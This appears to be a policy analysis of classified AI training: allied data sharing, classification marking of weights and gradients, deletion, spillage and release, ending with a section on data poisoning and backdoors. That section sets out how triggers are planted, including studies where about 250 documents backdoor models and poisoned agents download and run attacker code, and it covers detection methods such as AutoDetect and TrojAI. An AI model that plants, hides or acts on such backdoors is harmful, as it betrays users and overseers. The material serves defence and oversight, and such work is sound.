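Because France owns the Asgard computer, it keeps physical control of the weights of models trained there, even if the ministry quarrels with a supplier. Companies are still involved. An American firm helped to supply the computer, and ActuIA's *AMIAD inaugurates its research hub and signs partnership with Mistral AI* describes an agreement between the agency and Mistral, France's best-known developer of language models. A base model from any company could come with a hidden flaw. State ownership also doesn't enforce need-to-know restrictions, which are necessary because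 two analysts who can both use Asgard may not be entitled to read the same reports.

### NATO's isolated cloud

In November 2025, Google Cloud announced a contract with NATO's communications agency to supply an air-gapped cloud for the alliance's Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre in Poland (Google Cloud, 2025). Google had won a similar contract from the British defence ministry a few months earlier, according to Computer Weekly's *Google wins multimillion-pound contract to supply sovereign cloud services to Nato*.

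NATO also has principles for the responsible use of AI, which closely match the British ones. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was developing a certification standard based on responsible AI in November 2024. A shared certificate could save allies from repeating each other's tests, but it would not entitle anyone to see secret information. An air gap keeps outsiders away from the data but does not address the secrets that NATO's 32 members keep from one another.

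### Ukraine's locked platform

Ukraine lets other countries train models on its combat footage without giving them the footage. It announced the policy in March 2026, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models* (2026). *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) reports that on 24 August the United Kingdom became the first foreign partner to gain access to Avengers AI Labs, the platform for this training.

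Up to 12 British defence companies may train models in Ukraine's Avengers Labs, and the data never leave the protected system, according to Mukhina (2026) in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*. A defence source told Rozouvan (2026), in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*, that Britain is considering using the data to identify targets and support decisions. Denmark followed in November with a letter of intent, Singsit (2026) reports in *Ukraine, Denmark agree on defence AI cooperation, Avengers Labs access*.

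The platform protects the original files well because companies never hold the footage. A trained model's weights are harder to control. For a British drone to use a recognition model trained on the platform, the weights have to leave the platform, and they may contain traces of the footage. Ukraine could refuse a company further training, but it could not reliably recall weights already on drones, so the terms for releasing a finished model matter as much as the protection of the data.

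Restricting access to the footage also makes it harder for the British to follow their own rules. Under JSP 936, the responsible officer must be satisfied that foreign data meet British policy, and the team must document where the data came from. But partners train their models without direct access to the databases, according to Particle.news' *Ukraine Opens Secure Battlefield Data to Allies for AI Training*. If so, British engineers cannot freely search the footage for lorries mislabelled as missile launchers. They have to trust Ukraine's records or find the errors by testing the finished model.

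### One model, three allies

On the Ukrainian platform, one government sets the terms. Matters become harder when several governments contribute secrets to the same model. Imagine that Britain, Norway and Canada train a model on their reports about a foreign navy's submarines. Allies commonly share intelligence under originator control, which means that the state that supplied a report decides who else may receive it. If they apply the same principle to the model, only states entitled to every report may use it:

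R(w) = ∩ R(d)

A state may use a model only if it may see every document the model was trained on. Suppose Britain, Canada and Norway train a model on their combined reports. Britain and Canada release their reports to each other, Norway and the United States, while Norway releases its reports to Britain, Canada and Denmark. The three partners may use the model, but the United States may not, because it is not cleared to see Norway's reports. One badly chosen document can also exclude a partner. If a single Canadian report was meant only for Britain, Norway may not use the model, even though its own reports helped to train it.

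A state can be allowed to use the model without receiving a copy of the weights. If the model runs in a British enclave, staff there can log every question from Norwegian and Canadian analysts and cut off access the same day if something goes wrong. Once Norway and Canada have copies, nobody can do this for all three countries. Handing over the weights is therefore best treated as a permanent release of every report used in training. But someone has to host the model, and the host gains an advantage over its partners. All three might accept a NATO agency as host more readily than any one of their governments, although the agency would still have to satisfy them about which of its staff could access the weights.

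If Canada withdrew its consent, the sure remedy, as after a data spill, would be to delete the model and train a new one on only the British and Norwegian reports. The partners could prepare by training three spare models, each without one country's reports. An alliance of 32 members would need 32 spares to cover the withdrawal of any one member, and more than four billion models to cover every combination of members.

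Switchable modules would be more practical. Each ally could train a module in its own enclave, as in FlexOlmo, and the host would delete Canada's module if Canada withdrew. This works only if no Canadian report has influenced the shared weights, and deleting the host's module does not remove copies that other states already hold.

Alliances already accept that an ally cannot completely withdraw a secret it has shared. Norwegian analysts who have read a Canadian report, for example, cannot unread it. This is a good reason not to demand perfect removal of shared data from a trained model. However, analysts forget details and their superiors can order them not to pass on what they know, whereas anyone who holds a copy of the model can query it as often as they like.

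Current guidance gives the three allies only limited help. JSP 936 treats shared AI mainly as an ethical matter. British officers should make sure, as far as possible, that a partner will use British models and data in line with British policy. The UK Ministry of Defence wrote in 2024 that the details of how to make allied systems work together, both ethically and technically, were "a live discussion".

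Members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, have cooperated on data security. *Artificial intelligence (AI) data security* (2025), which New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre wrote with the US National Security Agency and other partners, gives organisations general guidance on securing the data they use to train, test and run AI. Following it would help each of the three allies protect its own reports, but they would still have to negotiate who may receive the finished model.

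They may also depend on a country that contributed no reports. If they start from an American base model, US export controls could restrict what they do with the resulting model. JSP 936 recommends that teams check foreign controls on data, algorithms and models for this reason. Cole and Wilkinson report that some British policymakers worry about a "kill switch" in the American technology their forces rely on.

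## What would one standard for classified training data have to contain?

A single US standard for classified training data would need a rule like Britain's for marking trained models, and rules on at least eight other matters. Suppose the US Air Force wants a model that advises where to keep aircraft and spare parts when enemy missiles threaten its bases. A contractor fine-tunes a commercial base model on 200,000 unclassified maintenance logs, then on 40,000 secret satellite images of missile launchers, and finally on 3,000 top secret reports from one compartment. Many of those reports come from an informant in the enemy's missile force. The contractor saves a copy of the model after each stage.

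### Classifying what training produces

Training produces much more than the model's weights. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) lists gradients (the slopes that determine how far each weight moves), optimiser states (mostly running averages of past gradients) and validation results. Training also produces checkpoints (copies of the model saved along the way), synthetic data that the model generates, and test logs. Engineers may later distil the model by training a smaller one to imitate its answers.

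The government-wide guidance on AI and classified information has no marking rule for any of these. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO, 2026), which oversees classification across the government, issued it on 30 March. The guidance forbids staff to enter classified information into AI systems connected to anything not accredited to hold it. It also describes "closed" systems, such as pretrained models without updates, whose behaviour stays the same unless developers or administrators change it. A closed model can still have memorised sensitive details from its training data, such as an informant's name.

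A workable default would give anything computed from a classified record the same level and compartments as that record until an official decides otherwise. A contractor's blog post, Everforth ECS's *Securing Sensitive AI*, states that models trained on sensitive data "inherit the same classification", which overstates the public US rules but is a sensible starting point. Copyright lawyers have a similar problem. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) argues that weights might be a compressed copy of the training works or a new work derived from them. A classification standard can avoid having to settle that question by setting a default.

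Under this default, the order of training matters. If the contractor had mixed all the data from the start, every checkpoint would belong to the compartment. Because the contractor trains on the reports last, the Air Force also gets two less restricted models.

| Product | Default marking |
|---|---|
| Copy trained on the logs only | Unclassified, unless the logs reveal a secret in combination |
| Copy trained on logs and images | Secret |
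| Full model | Top secret, with the compartment |
| Gradients and optimiser states | The highest marking among the data and weights that produced them |
| Synthetic data and distilled models | At least the marking of the model that supplied the answers |
| Logs of extraction tests | The marking of the model tested, with fewer readers, because a successful test puts the secret in plain text |

The default may look excessive for gradients, which are only lists of adjustments. But a gradient can contain its training example outright. Suppose the first layer of a model computes y = Wx + b, where x holds the pixels of one image, and δᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to yᵢ. Then

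∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = δᵢxⱼ and ∂L/∂bᵢ = δᵢ, so xⱼ = (∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ) ÷ (∂L/∂bᵢ)

wherever δᵢ is not zero. Anyone who intercepts this gradient can recover the image by division. Training programs usually add together the gradients of many images, which makes recovery harder, but engineers who send gradients between two data centres should protect the line as if it carried the images.

Answers need a rule too. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), the joint guidance that New Zealand's cyber security centre helped to write, advises that AI output should generally have the same classification as "the input data". If that means only the question, an unclassified question to the full model produces an unclassified answer, even when the answer names the informant. A safer rule is

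level(answer) = max[level(question), level(retrieved documents), level(weights)]

with the compartments of all three. This will overclassify a great deal, since the full model's answer to a question about the boiling point of water would be top secret. Derivative classification has a milder form of the problem. In an example from ClearanceJobs' *What You Need to Know About Derivative Classification* (2020), a few top secret sentences make a whole summary top secret, but its author could leave them out. Analysts can limit the damage by using the least restricted copy that can do the job.

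### When harmless records add up

The executive order's rule on compilations could make even the copy trained only on maintenance logs secret. Suppose each log records whether one aircraft could fly on one day, and that 70 per cent could. An estimate of that share from n independent logs has a 95 per cent margin of error of about

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ n)

The margin of error is 18 percentage points with 25 logs, which is of little use to an enemy, and 0.9 points with 10,000 logs. If the Air Force considers its readiness secret once an outsider can estimate it to within 5 points, about 320 logs are enough to reach that threshold.

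A standard could require classification guides to state such thresholds, naming the quantity and the precision at which it becomes secret. But a threshold protects only the quantities that someone thought to list. The 200,000 logs form about 20 billion pairs, and training exploits any pattern among them that lowers the loss. A post on a blog at Canisius University in Buffalo, New York, contrasts this with older software for drawing inferences from military data, which worked from a finite list of rules that people had written. Its maintainers could realistically guarantee that it would not deduce anything above its classification level because they could read through the rules, which nobody can do in the same way with a model's weights.

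Reviewers can test whether the model copy trained only on logs can produce facts that the Air Force's classification guides list as secret. If it can estimate how many aircraft can fly, the copy should be marked secret, even though none of its training records were. Classifying every large collection as a precaution would be simpler, but it would end most unclassified training.

### A mark on every record

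Training software can apply these rules only if each record carries a mark the software can read. Classified documents already have paragraph markings, but images and log entries need marks too. Each mark should also name the office that produced the record, the countries that may receive it, and a date for review or deletion.

Many existing classification marks are wrong. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (2026) calls overclassification "rampant". One log wrongly marked top secret would raise the classification level of every later version of the model. A compartmented report wrongly marked unclassified would enter at the first stage and affect all three stages.

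The Air Force has been trying to automate marking for some years. In 2023 it hired a company to build software that tags complex documents with the right classification, according to The Defense Post's *Polysentry Receives US Air Force AI Data Management Contract* (2023). Its current system, the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), is a set of AI-aided tools meant to manage classification from the first decision to declassification. On 28 August 2026 the Air Force asked companies how they could help with ACME. IC News' *Air Force posts ACME RFI* gives the deadline as 4 September. Lawrence reports that the notice listed high error rates, outdated documentation and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages as problems.

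On 5 October Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small-scale pilot of ACME at the Pentagon within six months. If the pilot succeeds, ACME will become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for the Pentagon's original classification decisions, in which an official first determines that something is secret. By 24 November the Pentagon was rolling the system out, according to Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026).

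For training, the reference could be more useful than the automatic marking. If an official decided that pictures of a certain launcher were no longer secret, software could find every image and model affected. But a wrong entry would spread just as quickly, while one officer's careless mistake mostly affects one office.

### How accurate is machine marking?

There seems to be no public accuracy figure for ACME. The nearest evidence comes from an Air Force-sponsored experiment at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Gelbard and Hamilton, in *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification* (2025), trained several models to sort declassified government documents by their original level. The best type of model scored 0.75 on macro F1, which penalises misses and false alarms and counts each level equally. It identified just over 70 per cent of the top secret documents. At that rate, software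 would give a lower marking to almost 900 of the 3,000 compartmented reports.

That is too many, but the experiment probably understates what is possible now, because the training set was small, the scans were poor and the original human markings were uncertain. Gelbard and Hamilton suggest giving models access to the official classification guides, which theirs lacked.

The State Department did much better on a different task. It trained software on earlier declassification decisions and used it to review diplomatic cables from 1997, with people involved throughout. ExecutiveGov's *Eric Stein Says State Department Used AI, Machine Learning in Declassification Pilot* gives the accuracy as 97 per cent. Stein, the official in charge, added that some of the remaining 3 per cent were not review decisions. Still, an error rate of 3 per cent per page would leave 4.2 million pages of the Pentagon's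 backlog wrongly marked. The accuracy figure also treats releasing a secret and withholding a harmless cable as equal errors, although the first is worse.

Human review will not catch all the errors, because the software's suggestions influence the reviewers. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making* (Stites, Howell and Baxley, 2023) reports a test of this at Sandia National Laboratories. Fourteen reviewers each judged 24 paragraphs about a weapon system, some with a correct suggestion, some with a wrong one and some with none. Correct suggestions improved their accuracy. When a machine-learning model wrongly labelled a classified paragraph "unclassified" and highlighted terms to explain itself, accuracy fell by 25 per cent compared with no suggestion. Accuracy did not fall significantly when a rule-based model made the same mistake without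 an explanation.

In a second test, with full-length documents and only seven people, correct suggestions doubled accuracy on classified documents and cut the time taken by 42 per cent. Reviewers who accepted a wrong "unclassified" suggestion were more confident than those who correctly rejected one. The samples are small, but wrong suggestions could plausibly mislead reviewers, and a standard could guard against this by making reviewers judge a random sample of documents before they see the software's suggestions. It should also require separate figures for secrets marked too low and harmless records marked too high.

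Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security told Lawrence that most information is not sensitive enough for a wrong marking to be worrying, but that AI could spread mistakes faster. That is fair for documents in general but less reassuring for training, because someone can correct a document's marking in a minute, while correcting a model may mean retraining it.

### Permission to train

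An analyst who is allowed to read compartmented reports should not automatically be allowed to train a model on them. Ordinary file permissions can't enforce this distinction. *Threat Modeling for AI* notes that training typically needs only read access to the data. Read-only access prevents a training program from altering the reports, but anyone who can open them already has all the access the program needs.

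A standard should therefore create a separate permission to train. The office that produced a report would include this permission in the report's mark, for a stated purpose and group of users, and the training computers would reject any record without it. *The Collection Fallacy* (Feldman, 2026) describes a similar distinction in interim guidance on intelligence data that the intelligence director's office issued in November 2024. Under that guidance, an agency that merely acquires a commercial model has not "collected" the model's training data, but an agency that fine-tunes a model on data covered by the intelligence rules must follow all the usual requirements for keeping and searching that data.

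Getting consent will be slow, and training would usually have to go ahead without some of the reports. If the 3,000 reports come from 40 offices and each office independently has a 95 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them agree is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 per cent. Offices should have to give a reason for refusing, or many will refuse out of habit.

### Information that the law requires agencies to delete

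Some of the reports may mention Americans. Executive Order 12333, the main order on US intelligence activities, and the attorney general's guidelines under it restrict how agencies keep and search information about Americans. Feldman argues that these rules depend on information being in separate pieces that staff can tag, query and delete, but training a model turns records into statistical weights.

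Suppose one report names an American engineer who repaired a telephone exchange near the missile base, and the agency has five years to decide whether it may keep the name. If it may not, deleting the report does not remove what the model has memorised from it. NSA's guidance on deletion covers securely erasing drives before staff reuse or discard them. It does not help with a model still in service, and unlearning is too unreliable to satisfy a legal duty.

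The strictest solution is to give each model an expiry date:

expiry(w) = min deadline(d)

The agency would have to delete or retrain the model by the earliest deadline of any record in its training data. If 300 of the reports mention Americans and their deadlines fall evenly over five years, one falls about every six days, so the agency would have to act almost at once. The agency could more practically leave out reports until it has decided to keep them, and remove Americans' names from those it uses. Software that finds 99 per cent of 300 names would still miss about three, so people need to check the result.

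Rules about searching are even harder to transfer to a model. An analyst who types the engineer's name into a database is plainly searching for an American, and the agency can ask for a justification. But a model might give the name in reply to a general question about telephone exchanges, and the analyst would have no reason to seek approval before asking it.

Deletion also conflicts with keeping a permanent record of what went into a model. NSA recommends a signed ledger to which staff can only add entries, but acknowledges that staff may need to delete older material. The ledger can satisfy both needs if it holds an identifier for each report but none of its text. An inspector could then confirm that a particular report went into the model and that someone later deleted the report.

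### Spillage into a model

Suppose 12 of the compartmented reports are mistakenly added to the folder of secret images during the second stage. The standard should already state who takes the model offline, how quickly they must find every copy and distilled version, and which checkpoint they return to. Frequent checkpoints within a stage would preserve little of that stage's training, because the first of 12 stray records in shuffled data appears, on average, one-thirteenth of the way through. The contractor should keep a checkpoint from before training begins on each new kind of data.

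A system can also be contaminated after it is fielded. ISOO describes "open" AI systems that may change their internal parameters in response to what users enter. If the Air Force's model worked this way, an analyst who pasted in a compartmented report could change the weights for every user. The standard should allow a model to learn from users only through a new, approved training run.

A spill is hardest to handle when every record was in the right place. Suppose the copy trained on logs and images infers the date of a top secret operation from unusual patterns of maintenance and launcher movements. The Canisius post argues that a system that learns something above its classification level must go offline immediately so that staff can sanitise it, but in this case staff have nothing obvious to remove. The quickest remedy is to raise the model's classification and move it to a higher enclave,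 if one has room, though its existing users would lose access to it.

### Downgrading and release

So far these rules can only raise a model's classification. Classified documents usually have a declassification date, and the standard could give a model the latest date among its training documents, but some documents have none. US federal regulations on nuclear information, published online in the eCFR, prohibit automatic declassification of Restricted Data, which is mainly information about nuclear weapons, and of certain intelligence on foreign nuclear programmes. If one of the 3,000 reports describes an enemy warhead, the whole model may have no declassification date. If a report contains Restricted Data, the Air Force can't settle the matter alone, because the Department of Energy has authority over that information across the government. Keeping nuclear documents out of general training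 sets would be wise.

Civilian researchers already have a procedure for releasing results from confidential data. In Britain they work inside trusted research environments, whose staff independently check every result for disclosure risk before releasing it. *A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models* (2025) reports that researchers can train models there but can't take them out, and cites a study that found a shortage of the knowledge and tools needed to check the models. The military would have the same shortage, and its mistakes would have more serious consequences.

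A release rule should at least require testers independent of the project to try to extract every listed secret, and to set the pass mark before they begin. It also needs a register of earlier releases, because an enemy can combine them. With differential privacy, the losses add up, so two models trained on the same reports, each with an ε of 2, together guarantee only an ε of 4. The Air Force can often avoid downgrading the full model by giving mechanics who need help with repairs the copy trained only on logs, if that copy passes the aggregation test.

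The standard also has to control how a released model leaves its enclave. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) proposes "Weight Enclaves", isolated networks for every system with direct access to the weights. Each enclave would sit in a single facility and limit outgoing data, with larger transfers made on encrypted physical media. If the limit were one megabit per second, a thief would need about 13 days to send out a 140-gigabyte model, but far less than a second to send out an informant's name. The limit would therefore help protect the model as a whole but do little to protect any one secret inside it.

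### What the contractor keeps

The Pentagon's March 2026 plan leaves open what the contractor may keep. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* argues that the Pentagon's strategy for acquiring intellectual property rights in military AI is conflicted, although it needs systems it can modify and upgrade.

Fine-tuning makes ownership awkward because the finished weights combine the work of two parties:

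w_full = w_base + Δw

A contract could leave the base weights with the company and give the government Δw, the changes made by classified training. But the government can't run Δw without the base model, so the contract should also license the base weights to the government for as long as the Air Force uses the model, even if another firm takes over maintenance. The company should not keep Δw, because anyone who has the base weights can add Δw to them and obtain the full model.

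The company's engineers will also learn things that are not in any file. One may discover that smaller training steps work better on blurred images, which has commercial value and reveals almost nothing. Another may remember that the model misses launchers under a certain kind of netting, which would help an enemy. The contract could list the general methods that the company may reuse and require a review for everything else. But it can't make engineers forget what they learned, and good companies would charge more or decline the work if the government claimed ownership of every improvement in technique.

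### Accepting another service's approval

Suppose the Navy now wants the same model. The two services already share some guidance in the Pentagon's *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025), which fits AI into the department's general process for managing security risk. A standard could build on this by separating evidence about the model from evidence about its surroundings. The Navy would accept the Air Force's list of training data and its extraction results, then examine only its own network and users. If the Navy refused to accept this evidence, it would have to explain why in writing within, say, 30 days.

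Navy officials would still have good reasons for caution, because they must answer for the risk on their own systems and gain little personally from approving a model quickly. Even after approval, only sailors admitted to the compartment could use the model.

### Should every service follow the same rules?

The case for uniform rules is strongest where data move between services. If the Air Force marks gradients secret and the Army leaves them unclassified, a spy could get them from the Army's copy. ISOO tells each agency to update its own policies, which could produce many different rules for the same kind of data. A supplier with four military customers might then need four ways of storing the same kind of checkpoint.

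A single standard would also let one service rely on another's review instead of repeating it, though a second review has some value. If the Air Force and the Navy each have a 10 per cent chance of missing a flaw, and their errors are independent, both will miss it only 1 per cent of the time. If the Navy relies on the Air Force's review, the chance stays at 10 per cent. But reviewers who run the same tests tend to miss the same flaws, so the Navy would gain more by running different tests.

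One standard could require the same kind of label on every model even if operators protect their models differently. Opponents can reasonably object to uniform controls, because the services do very different work. A sonar model on a submarine is used by a small crew and has no permanent network connection, while an office assistant may have a million users. Rules written for the assistant might require daily central monitoring, which the submarine can't provide.

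Small firms would bear a heavier burden. If compliance cost $500,000 regardless of a firm's size, it would take 25 per cent of a $2 million contract but 0.25 per cent of a $200 million one. Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to weigh security against the effects of delay. The Pentagon could reduce the burden by letting small firms train models in a government enclave that already meets the standard. This would cost public money but spare each firm from building its own enclave.

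The rules could also become outdated quickly. ISOO observes that AI is often developed and adopted faster than the government can write guidance. In *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Sherman (2025) gives the example of policymakers who were preoccupied with the quantity of training data seven or eight years earlier and have since turned to model weights. Sherman warns against a "one-size-fits-all" approach that protects one component and neglects the others. A common standard could avoid treating all AI data alike by covering each component separately.

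Sherman compared seven components of AI systems, from training and testing data to weights and the interfaces through which programs use a model, with existing security practices. Access controls, monitoring and encryption could reduce many of the risks. At least two risks, poisoned training data and backdoors hidden in a model, need new protections. Access controls, for example, don't stop a false record that arrives through an approved source.

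Need-to-know is a third gap for classified training, but the uniform part of a standard can still be fairly short. It can adopt the existing controls by reference and add common rules for marking, permission to train, deletion and release. Thresholds and test methods belong in an annex that the Pentagon revises perhaps twice a year. A firm halfway through a training run should be able to finish under the old annex, unless the revision fixes a known leak.

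## How can training data or a model be sabotaged, and can it be detected?

A contractor could follow every rule on marking, deletion and release and still deliver a sabotaged model, because those rules control what comes out of a model rather than what goes into it. Data poisoning means tampering with training data to change what a model learns. The crudest kind just makes the model worse, for example by labelling missile launchers as lorries, and ordinary accuracy tests can reveal it. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, such as a rare phrase or a painted pattern. It is harder to find because the model otherwise works normally.

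### How a backdoor gets into the weights

Suppose an attacker adds pictures of tanks to a vehicle recogniser's training data. Each tank has a small painted square on it, and each label reads "lorry". The training program now lowers the loss on two groups of pictures:

L(w) = −Σ log p_w(correct label | clean picture) − Σ log p_w("lorry" | tank with square)

The two sums hardly conflict because the square never appears in the clean pictures, so the model can learn to recognise tanks and also learn that a square means "lorry". A test on clean pictures measures only the first sum, and a random test is very unlikely to contain the square.

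An attacker has four main ways to sabotage training data or a model. The first is to alter public web data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of the text in Wikipedia, or about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, a typical pretraining collection. Large image collections are vulnerable because parts of them are hosted on many different websites. If one site's domain name expires, an attacker can buy it and replace the images.

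Bought or labelled data gives an attacker more control. A hired labeller decides what the model learns to call each object. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate.

An enemy can also stage what a sensor sees, which lets it control the image but usually not the label. If an army paints squares on its tanks, opposing analysts will still label them as tanks, and the model learns nothing false. Decoys work better because an analyst fooled by a dummy tank will label it as a real one. Staging therefore works well for teaching a model false facts but poorly for planting a backdoor, although an enemy can easily use paint to trigger a backdoor that somebody else has planted.

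Finally, the base model may already be damaged when it arrives. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes researchers who showed they could distribute a tampered model under a name resembling a trusted one. The security company Wiz found weaknesses in commercial AI platforms that could have let intruders alter customers' models. Signed records of a model's origin help against both threats, but they can't reveal whether the original developer unknowingly trained on poisoned data.

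### The 250 documents

Souly and colleagues tested researchers' long-held assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. They trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones more text, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish.

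The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents came to about 420,000 of 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016 per cent. If the attack had needed a fixed share of the training data, poisoning the largest model as heavily as the smallest would have taken about 5,400 documents.

After the trigger, the model wrote gibberish, a mild behaviour that Souly and colleagues chose because they could measure it during pretraining. Behaviour such as obeying harmful requests usually shows only after further training. An analyst would notice gibberish immediately and stop using the model. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, but in a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text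 gradually weakened the effect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore warns against concluding that 250 documents could make a leading model steal data.

Souly and colleagues planted a harmful behaviour during fine-tuning, a stage closer to the work a military contractor would do. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. An agency therefore can't count on a large amount of clean data to dilute a few bad records.

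Poisoned records can look harmless. In *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), the reply in each poisoned fine-tuning example was only a word of agreement, such as "Sure", yet the trigger later led the model to continue with harmful content. A filter that searches training data for dangerous text would find nothing in those replies.

### A backdoor that runs commands

A year later, to test harmful behaviour, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of them poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The planted behaviour was to download and run a program from the attacker's server, which would let the attacker do almost anything on the machine.

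The backdoor survived, and one of its triggers was an ordinary file path containing a company's name, of the kind that might appear on that company's own computers. With that trigger, the largest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 per cent of the test requests, compared with 51.9 per cent for the middle model and 13.1 per cent for the smallest. A rare string of symbols, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, was much less effective, with a rate of 10.5 per cent for the largest model.

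Counting an attack as successful if any of 32 attempts works makes it look more reliable than it is. A result of 92.7 per cent could reflect an average success rate of only about 8 per cent per attempt, since 1 − 0.92³² is about 0.93. But the measure is fair for an agent that thousands of people use every day, because the attacker needs to succeed only once.

The poisoned agents issued the command without the trigger in at most 0.06 per cent of samples, and they did as well as clean models on general tests. Hu and colleagues also found that poisoned documents worked better when they stated the rule in ordinary prose than when they imitated conversations with an assistant. This makes them harder to filter out, because ordinary prose has no distinctive format.

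This attack used about 100 million poisoned tokens, about 240 times as many as the gibberish experiment. The largest model still misbehaved sometimes when only 0.0005 per cent of its training data was poisoned, which is 500,000 tokens and close to the amount in the 250 documents. It is unclear whether such behaviour depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data, because all three models trained on the same amount of text. If the share matters, poisoning 0.1 per cent of a 15-trillion-token collection would take 15 billion tokens, and somebody would probably notice.

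### Poisoning a vehicle recogniser

The best public test on military images produced less alarming results. In *AutoDetect*, a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) compiled the MilCivVeh dataset from 1,456 public images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They pasted a small coloured patch into some of the training images and relabelled the objects in those images as military trucks. They then added the patch to every test image and counted how often the model misidentified other objects as military trucks.

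The study tested attacks on two common object detectors, YOLOv3 and YOLOv10, using patches of nine sizes. The table shows the most successful patch in each case. Before poisoning, the F1 score on clean images was 94.2 for YOLOv3 and 94.9 for YOLOv10.

| Model | Training images poisoned (%) | Highest attack success (%) | F1 on clean images in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 30 | 28.9 | 80.1 |
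| YOLOv3 | 40 | 52.2 | 71.5 |
| YOLOv10 | 20 | 10.0 | 87.9 |
| YOLOv10 | 30 | 39.4 | 79.9 |
| YOLOv10 | 40 | 49.5 | 69.1 |

An attacker who can corrupt 40 per cent of an army's training images largely controls the project already, and the drop in accuracy would reveal the attack. It isn't clear that the patch caused the errors, because the poisoned models often mistook objects for trucks just as frequently in clean images. The wrong labels alone may explain much of the result, which makes this attack closer to crude sabotage than to a working backdoor.

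The experiment does not prove that military recognisers are hard to poison. The same attack had reached 75.7 per cent on a civilian dataset with 30 per cent of the images poisoned. Liezenga and colleagues also point out that attacks on simpler image classifiers need far less poisoned data, and someone may yet adapt those attacks to object detectors.

### Finding the poisoned images

AutoDetect, the method that gives the study its name, looks for patches before training begins. It uses an autoencoder, a model that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary photographs rebuilds ordinary scenes well and strange patterns badly. The software slides a small square window across the image and takes the worst result:

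score(image) = max over all windows of the average rebuilding error in the window

AutoDetect flags an image if its score is unusually high compared with scores from clean images. On MilCivVeh, AutoDetect had an AUC of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance. PAD, an existing method for locating patches, reached 0.902, and a method borrowed from factory inspection reached 0.538.

AutoDetect is weak at detecting small patches. On a large civilian collection, its standard version did no better than chance against patches 10 pixels wide (AUC 0.503), and shrinking the window to match raised the AUC only to 0.632. When Liezenga and colleagues attacked YOLOv10 with 30 per cent of the images poisoned, the 10-pixel patch had the highest success rate of any patch, although they doubt that such small patches can poison a model effectively. They also added every patch by computer, so nobody knows how well the method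 would find one painted on a real tank in bad light.

When poisoned images are rare, most of the images a detector flags may be clean. In the test, half of the images were poisoned. Suppose instead that an army has 100,000 images, of which 100 are poisoned, and its detector catches 90 per cent of the poisoned images but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the clean ones. It would flag 90 poisoned images and 4,995 clean ones. Checking about 5,000 images by hand is much less work than checking 100,000, but an army that simply deleted everything flagged might lose its rarest and most useful images.

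### What TrojAI learned

If a model has already been trained on poisoned data, or a company will not show its training data, the buyer can examine only the finished model. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to work on this problem. Reese and colleagues wrote the programme's final report.

The programme ran as a series of contests. NIST and several laboratories trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. In each round, research teams built detectors using sample models labelled as backdoored or clean, and NIST then ran the detectors on models the teams had never seen. The first rounds used image classifiers. Later rounds covered text, object detection, game-playing agents and cybersecurity, and the last added language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

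Weight analysis, one of the two approaches that did best, looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. For instance, a classifier with a backdoor has learned to accept almost any picture as the attacker's chosen class, which can leave unusually large weights attached to that class. The method is quick and needs no input data, but it needs many clean and backdoored models to learn from.

Trigger inversion instead tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each possible target label t, software searches for a change δ that turns all kinds of inputs into t:

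δ̂ = arg min [−Σ log p_w(t | x + δ) + λ size(δ)]

where λ sets how strongly the search prefers small changes. If a tiny square turns almost every picture into a "lorry", the model probably has a backdoor. The search takes much more computation, and it assumes that the trigger is small and consistent.

The results below are the best AUC in each round for trigger inversion and, where available, for a simple form of weight analysis.

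| Round | Trigger inversion | Simple weight analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Game-playing agents, August 2023 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Hostile network traffic, February 2024 | 0.71 | – |
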